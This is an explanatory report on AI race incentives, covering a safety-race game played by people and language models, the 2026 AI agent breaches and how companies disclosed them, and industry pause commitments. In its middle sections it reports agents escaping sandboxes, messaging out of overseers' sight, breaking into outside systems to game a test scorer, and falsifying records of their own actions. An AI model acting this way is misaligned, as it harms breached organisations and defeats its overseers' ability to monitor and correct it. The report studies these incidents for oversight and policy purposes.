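In each round, both players choose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. An unsafe step also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe step. Before choosing again, the players see each other's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so players can't plan their moves around a known last round.

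The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe step, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who took the unsafe step in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes behind never faces a setback and keeps the points from each round.

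These rules give the following expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Each player, both always safe | Each player, both always unsafe | A player who takes one unsafe step against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, players do far better if both stay safe than if both race. But a player who takes a single unsafe step breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at little risk, unless the rival takes one too.

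Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60 and 90 percent. This may be partly because the higher maximum lowers the value of that first unsafe step only from 103 points to 99, as the table shows.

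The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which took unsafe steps somewhat more often than the other two. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and regressions support this result. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that the average player across all three groups chose the unsafe step 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds.

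The best predictor of an unsafe step was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would take an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. For example, a player who took an unsafe step half the time after a safe move would take one about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe move. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far.

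The result in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out the players' first moves. Players who had just taken an unsafe step were, if anything, more likely to take another when they were ahead.

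The rules also let a player who is behind risk little by trying to catch up, because a player who takes unsafe steps and still loses suffers no penalty for them. In contrast, a disaster caused by the second-placed AI company could hurt everyone. It isn't obvious how people would play if they shared the risk. The player who was behind would have more to lose, but a careful player's own caution would protect them less.

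The players were online volunteers, 44 percent of them South African, who played for small stakes. They had no company to lose and no shareholders, regulators or safety teams to answer to. The experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness even in a simple game, but it doesn't measure how often chief executives would do the same.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of moves per model with 340 from people. Most of the models are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models.

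The models differed far more from one another than people's average would suggest. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe step 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54 percent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. For five of the models, the paper breaks down unsafe play over the whole race by maximum risk:

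| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 took the unsafe step almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, a difference that its average obscures. This roughly maximizes the score of two identical players, because a pair that races scores slightly higher at 10 percent and far lower at 90 percent. Playing against a copy may make this easier, because the copy is likely to choose the same way. Real competitors would run different models, and these results don't show what happens when a cautious model plays a reckless one.

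A similar average can also hide different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano took unsafe steps about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's moves. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, but only 7 percent in the same kind of model for GPT-5.4-nano. People's opening moves also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening moves into eleven common patterns and found that people used all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. An experiment that used models in place of people would lose most of that variety.

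Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe step 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Han and colleagues' evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play spreads more easily in larger races, but neither language model's rate of unsafe play rose steadily with group size. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. The larger races also used different per-round payoffs from the two-player game, so comparing their results would be misleading.

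Instructions had a much larger effect than group size. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent changed unsafe play by 46 points in Gemini 3 Flash and hardly at all in the two GPT models. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, a sentence in the agents' instructions could affect those decisions more than the level of danger does.

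It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent. The seven models may have understood the game better, but their moves alone don't show whether they did.

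A model might also recognise the race as a research exercise, or pick the safe step because its training made it prefer anything labelled safe. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the seven models recognised the game. A low rate of unsafe play is therefore poor evidence that a model would be careful in a real company.

### Which institutions the games tested

Neither experiment compared a race with institutions to one without them. Players in the two-player game couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or call in an inspector. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, monitoring, commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown as subjects for later experiments. Teams in Intelligence Rising negotiated and signed treaties, but they could negotiate in every game, so there is no comparison group without negotiation.

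In the two-player game, each player could see everything the other did. Players responded to their rivals' moves, as a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires, but the average player still took unsafe steps more than half the time. The experiment had no comparison group in which rivals' moves were hidden, so it is unclear whether seeing them made players more or less careful.

The setback is the closest thing to a test of penalties. It affects points the way a regulator would if it sometimes caught a reckless winner and confiscated everything, with each unsafe step making detection more likely. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect on people, though they might respond differently to a fine than to an accident.

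A penalty could work better if it exposed the winner to the maximum risk after a single unsafe step, rather than starting small. Against an always-safe rival over nine rounds, that step would be worth 44 points at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 11 at 90 percent, less than the 59 from staying safe. At 10 percent it would still be worth 99, so even this penalty would fail if the regulator rarely caught anyone.

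## How companies disclosed the AI agent breaches of 2026

Most of the organisations known to have had AI agents break into their systems in 2026 learned of the breaches only when a developer told them. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that agents in training or under test had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and Google had cases too. Each developer then had to decide whom to tell, how much to disclose and how soon.

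### Who revealed what

Hugging Face, whose website people use to share AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion by OpenAI's unreleased model without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware.

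According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity, its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it announced its involvement on 21 July. Unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it by the time OpenAI noticed anything.

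The Australian case took much longer to become public. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by a minister on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time, which makes the delay 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told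 the public about the breach in late September.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for breaches by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

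At least twice, journalists reported a breach before the developer publicly acknowledged it. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The company acknowledged this on 5 September, after a news report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to Fortune (2026), so it is unclear whether officials knew before the public did or also learned from the press. Around 19 September, Google confirmed a case from May, also after a press report.

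| Case | Breach | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure | First to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | by 21 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | 24 July | 27 July, with one still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
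| German wiki (OpenAI) | spring | – | – | by 5 September | Reuters |

### Where the time went

The disclosure lag has two main parts: the time a developer takes to notice a breach, and the time it then takes to tell anyone. The dates above give these lags for the first three cases:

| Case | Breach to discovery | Discovery to notice | Breach to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days at most | 5 days (victim), 10 days (OpenAI) |
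| Medicare portal | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | over 90 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |

Anthropic took about three months to find out what had happened, then told the victims quickly. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach would have made almost no difference in that case, though it could have brought the Medicare notice forward by several weeks. To shorten the rest of the delay, developers would have to check their agents' actions as they happen, or at least soon afterwards.

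Anthropic concedes that it could have reviewed its logs more thoroughly and monitored them in real time. Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests both believed the test machines had no internet access, and neither had checked carefully enough.

OpenAI's eight days at Hugging Face also look better than they should, because some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had permitted. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and let cybersecurity tests resume. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July, and three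 days later they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

For about six weeks before the attack, the people inside OpenAI who had seen the problem could not stop the tests. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

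The delay also affected OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found its first breaches within about a day. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May that agents were getting out of closed test environments, Anthropic might have looked eight weeks sooner. It might also have ignored the warning, since nobody had yet broken into a well-known company. Rivals can use a disclosure to check for the same fault, but the disclosing company bears most of the embarrassment. Each developer would gain if all of them disclosed early, but may prefer that someone else go first.

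Anthropic's own post shows some of this rivalry. In it, Anthropic commends OpenAI for publishing, then lists four ways its own incidents differed. For instance, it argues that its models used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown software flaw. That distinction is valid, but one of Anthropic's models kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real.

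### The reasons for waiting

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

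The timeline supports the apology better than the explanation. OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it sent a short email outlining what its model had read and offering a briefing. Anthropic took three days, with three cases to sort out. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, although that investigation was much bigger and continued for weeks. One difference is that the attack on Hugging Face was already widely known, while the Medicare portal's operators suspected nothing. Kwon agreed that they might never have found out without the email.

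In OpenAI's defence, the Medicare breach was one of many, and sorting through them takes time. The company found it in a review of billions of training and test runs, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But a company with that many cases could still send each victim a brief warning and follow up later, which is roughly what Kwon said OpenAI would do from then on.

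A second possible reason for delay is security, because publishing details of a weakness before its owner has fixed it can help other attackers. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Security is a good reason to delay telling the public, but not the victim, who has to fix the weakness. Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the weakness. By then the portal had been online for 88 days since the breach, including at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented it. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it during that time.

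Uncertainty about who was responsible explains part of the Hugging Face delay, because the victim couldn't identify the model and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. That uncertainty doesn't explain the Medicare or Anthropic cases, since both developers found those breaches in their own records and knew immediately whose agents they were.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports another explanation from the hearing. Kwon thought staff had looked for technical contacts because they treated the breach as a technical matter. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia opened it almost 36 hours later and at first rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after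 the email arrived.

The government, not OpenAI, was responsible for that nine-day delay. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement, and ministerial staff worried that the company might announce the breach first. Victims can have reasons for secrecy too, so telling them promptly doesn't guarantee that the public will find out.

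On 5 September, OpenAI promised a new reporting framework, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). By 18 September, news reports said OpenAI aimed to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had met the longer target, counting from 12 August, it would have disclosed the Medicare breach by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed anyone in Australia. The weakness in the targets is that OpenAI decides when a case is ready and how much investigation it needs.

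Disclosure has improved somewhat. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This had allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI also extended its search back to November 2025 and said it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any similar breach of Australian government websites. The inquiry had no independent way to check either company's search.

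### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI's first announcement left many questions open. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added seven bullet points, and in one it disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services during the attack.

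The next day, OpenAI agreed to a review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the reviewers published theirs the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside review was 91.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted the review and reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

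Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This corrected OpenAI's July announcement that its models broke in to get the answers to the test. Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks, and they already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject them.

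The reviewers also found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every example they found was a small and obvious experiment, and they saw no sign that an agent had hidden anything important this way. OpenAI's blog post of the same day doesn't mention the falsification. Developers reconstruct breaches from these records, as Anthropic did with its 141,006 runs, so an agent that could falsify them convincingly might hide a breach from its developer.

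On the reviewers' first visit, OpenAI gave them a few hundred transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers complained about the gaps, so OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a much fuller set. To check it, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the new set for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. OpenAI was not obliged to invite them back, and the review would have been much weaker if it had ended after the planned two days.

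OpenAI also set the scope of the review, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The review left out the warning signs in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The reviewers therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI let the tests continue. To learn why, the public has to rely on the company's own account, which the reviewers neither saw in advance nor checked.

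Two other limits are harder to fix. The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The reviewers also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a plane crash,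 so its investigators don't have to worry that a harsh report will keep them out of the next investigation.

According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. About a month later, Anthropic was still planning a review.

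### Why the danger came before release

Governments and customers pay most attention to an AI model when a company releases it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty to test or report on a model before release would not have applied to it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses the same gap to avoid sharing Agent-3 with British testers.

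Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had warned about this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). It argued that a company may use its most capable systems internally for a long time before anyone outside can examine them, while most rules and safety policies focus on systems the public can use.

The breaches also showed that a model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release, even if its abilities stay the same. To find out the most a model can do, developers test it with some of its safeguards switched off. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its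 released models would have blocked what its models did.

Testers have a good reason to switch off a filter that makes a model refuse to hack, because the test would otherwise measure the filter. But OpenAI could have monitored the tests without making them less informative, because monitoring lets the model act and alerts someone if it goes too far. The company already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it didn't run the software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident.

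OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its wider response, which included pausing some training, was costly and delayed its research. A company that responds this way alone loses time to its competitors, like the careful firm in the example of ten firms.

A rule on internal deployment could still miss these cases if it covered only the work a company gives its models, such as writing code or running experiments. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests. OpenAI says the Medicare breach did too, although the agent was doing an ordinary research task. The outside reviewers asked whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack had been in internal use or only under test. OpenAI told them the model was a research model not meant for production.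 It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the model from the reviewers' published answer, citing intellectual property.

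## Promises to slow down, from company policies to the White House accord

OpenAI made its own decision to pause some training after the breaches, and it could also decide when to resume. AI companies made several other promises in 2026 to slow down or to let outsiders check how carefully they work. The value of such a promise depends on whether it lapses when rivals don't make the same one, who would notice if the company broke it, who could enforce it and what the company would lose by breaking it.

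### Anthropic's pause becomes conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy called for stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

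Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead sets out what the company will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own safety, Anthropic will delay as long as it takes to match them. If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,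 Anthropic will try to copy it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These situations leave out the one that seems most likely, in which several companies are almost level and some are more careful than others. Anthropic would then have neither a significant lead nor uniformly careful rivals to match, so the policy wouldn't commit it to any delay. On Epoch AI's index, models have led for a median of about seven weeks, which is hardly clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second situation is also fragile, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise. If four rivals each had an independent 90 percent chance of making a strong safety case, there would be only about a 66 percent chance that all four succeeded.

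Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very burdensome protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any promise has this flaw if its maker also judges when it applies, and the new policy still has it because Anthropic judges whether it has a significant lead.

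Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause alone. One critic in the LessWrong comments argued that the change was "massive" because Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one all along.

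The critic seems right about what the old text conveyed to readers, but nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced it either. The company's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

Most of Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises concern information. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internally deployed models that it thinks add significant risk, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

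### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI paused some training regardless of what its rivals did. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It had just found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" danger level in its safety policy.

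OpenAI reported that the new precautions caused significant costs and delays to its research. It estimated that the extra monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this pause lasted 11 days. The two pauses add up to 25 days, about half the time a typical model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. The delay to OpenAI's next model could be shorter than 25 days, because some work continued, or longer, because some projects stayed on hold after the first two weeks.

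During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming.

Outsiders had little chance to check whether training was still paused. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The delay in disclosure was twice as long as the pause. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

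On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic also paused some training during these months, and OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release restrains a company less than pausing training does, because the company can still use the model internally, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

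### Amodei's plan for the whole industry

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies slow down together. An open letter in July had almost the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises Amodei's essay. He thinks misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

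His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would first give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they advance without checks. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

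Musk's alternative might make pacing harder, because withholding releases would lengthen the hidden period that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between those two might be enough to slow the frontier for a while, but Epoch AI's figures for June suggest it wouldn't work for long. Meta's best model was then about 6.7 points behind the leader, and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic had halved their pace while Meta kept advancing by 14 points a year, Meta would have caught up in just under a year. The scores are too uncertain to give an exact date, but two companies can't hold back for several years while a third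 continues at full speed.

### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

The second step may also be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research but would protect a pacing agreement only partly. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on limits.

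Agreements to develop new models more slowly raise a legitimate antitrust concern, because the companies could also spend less on research and charge more for the models they already have. A waiver would therefore require someone to check what the companies had actually agreed to.

A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid most of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal with one another. Anthropic's policy of matching its rivals' safety measures probably also carries less legal risk, since Anthropic decides alone how to respond to what it sees them do.

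The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the whole plan would protect established companies, because new ones would struggle to pay for compliance and it could hurt the open models that may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic. *The New Indian Express* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. It also notes that Anthropic is preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion.

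This objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A team of evaluators costs a small company a larger share of its budget than it costs Anthropic. But a limit on how fast the most capable models improve would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports to China and on distillation, and both would directly slow the companies that follow the American leaders most closely. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that lawmakers spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, and doing so would answer part of the objection.

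Even a legal agreement would need inspections inside data centres to catch cheating. *The New Indian Express* points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

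These terms give METR much more freedom than OpenAI gave METR and Redwood for the review of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, is also at an early stage.

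Accenture's role has drawn the most criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. According to Tom's Guide, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but The American Conservative writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture that amount.

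METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects to its ties as well. Part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. A rival asked to trust METR's findings about Anthropic could reasonably want a second evaluator, though these ties don't show that the findings are biased.

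The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compares them with the large rotating teams of examiners who work inside big banks. The Hugging Face review supports his point, since its three reviewers couldn't read all the material from one incident.

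Pacing would require an evaluator to tell a developer promptly how capable a competitor's unreleased models are, as the evaluator in Fudenberg and Koh's proposal would. METR reports on Anthropic's risks and practices, but no known term of their arrangement requires it to give OpenAI this information about Anthropic's models, which Anthropic would probably regard as a trade secret. The current evaluators make it more likely that someone notices a broken safety promise, but they don't yet give a competitor much reason to slow down.

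OpenAI seems to be further behind. The pilot review by METR and Redwood comes closest to an embedded evaluation of OpenAI with public results.

Alaga and Schuett had proposed a more demanding scheme several years earlier in *Coordinated pausing*. Under it, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and others doing related work all pause. In one version, a single auditor tests all the companies' models, which would make the results easier to compare and assure each company that its rivals faced the same test. In 2026, however, each company chose its own evaluators and decided separately when to pause.

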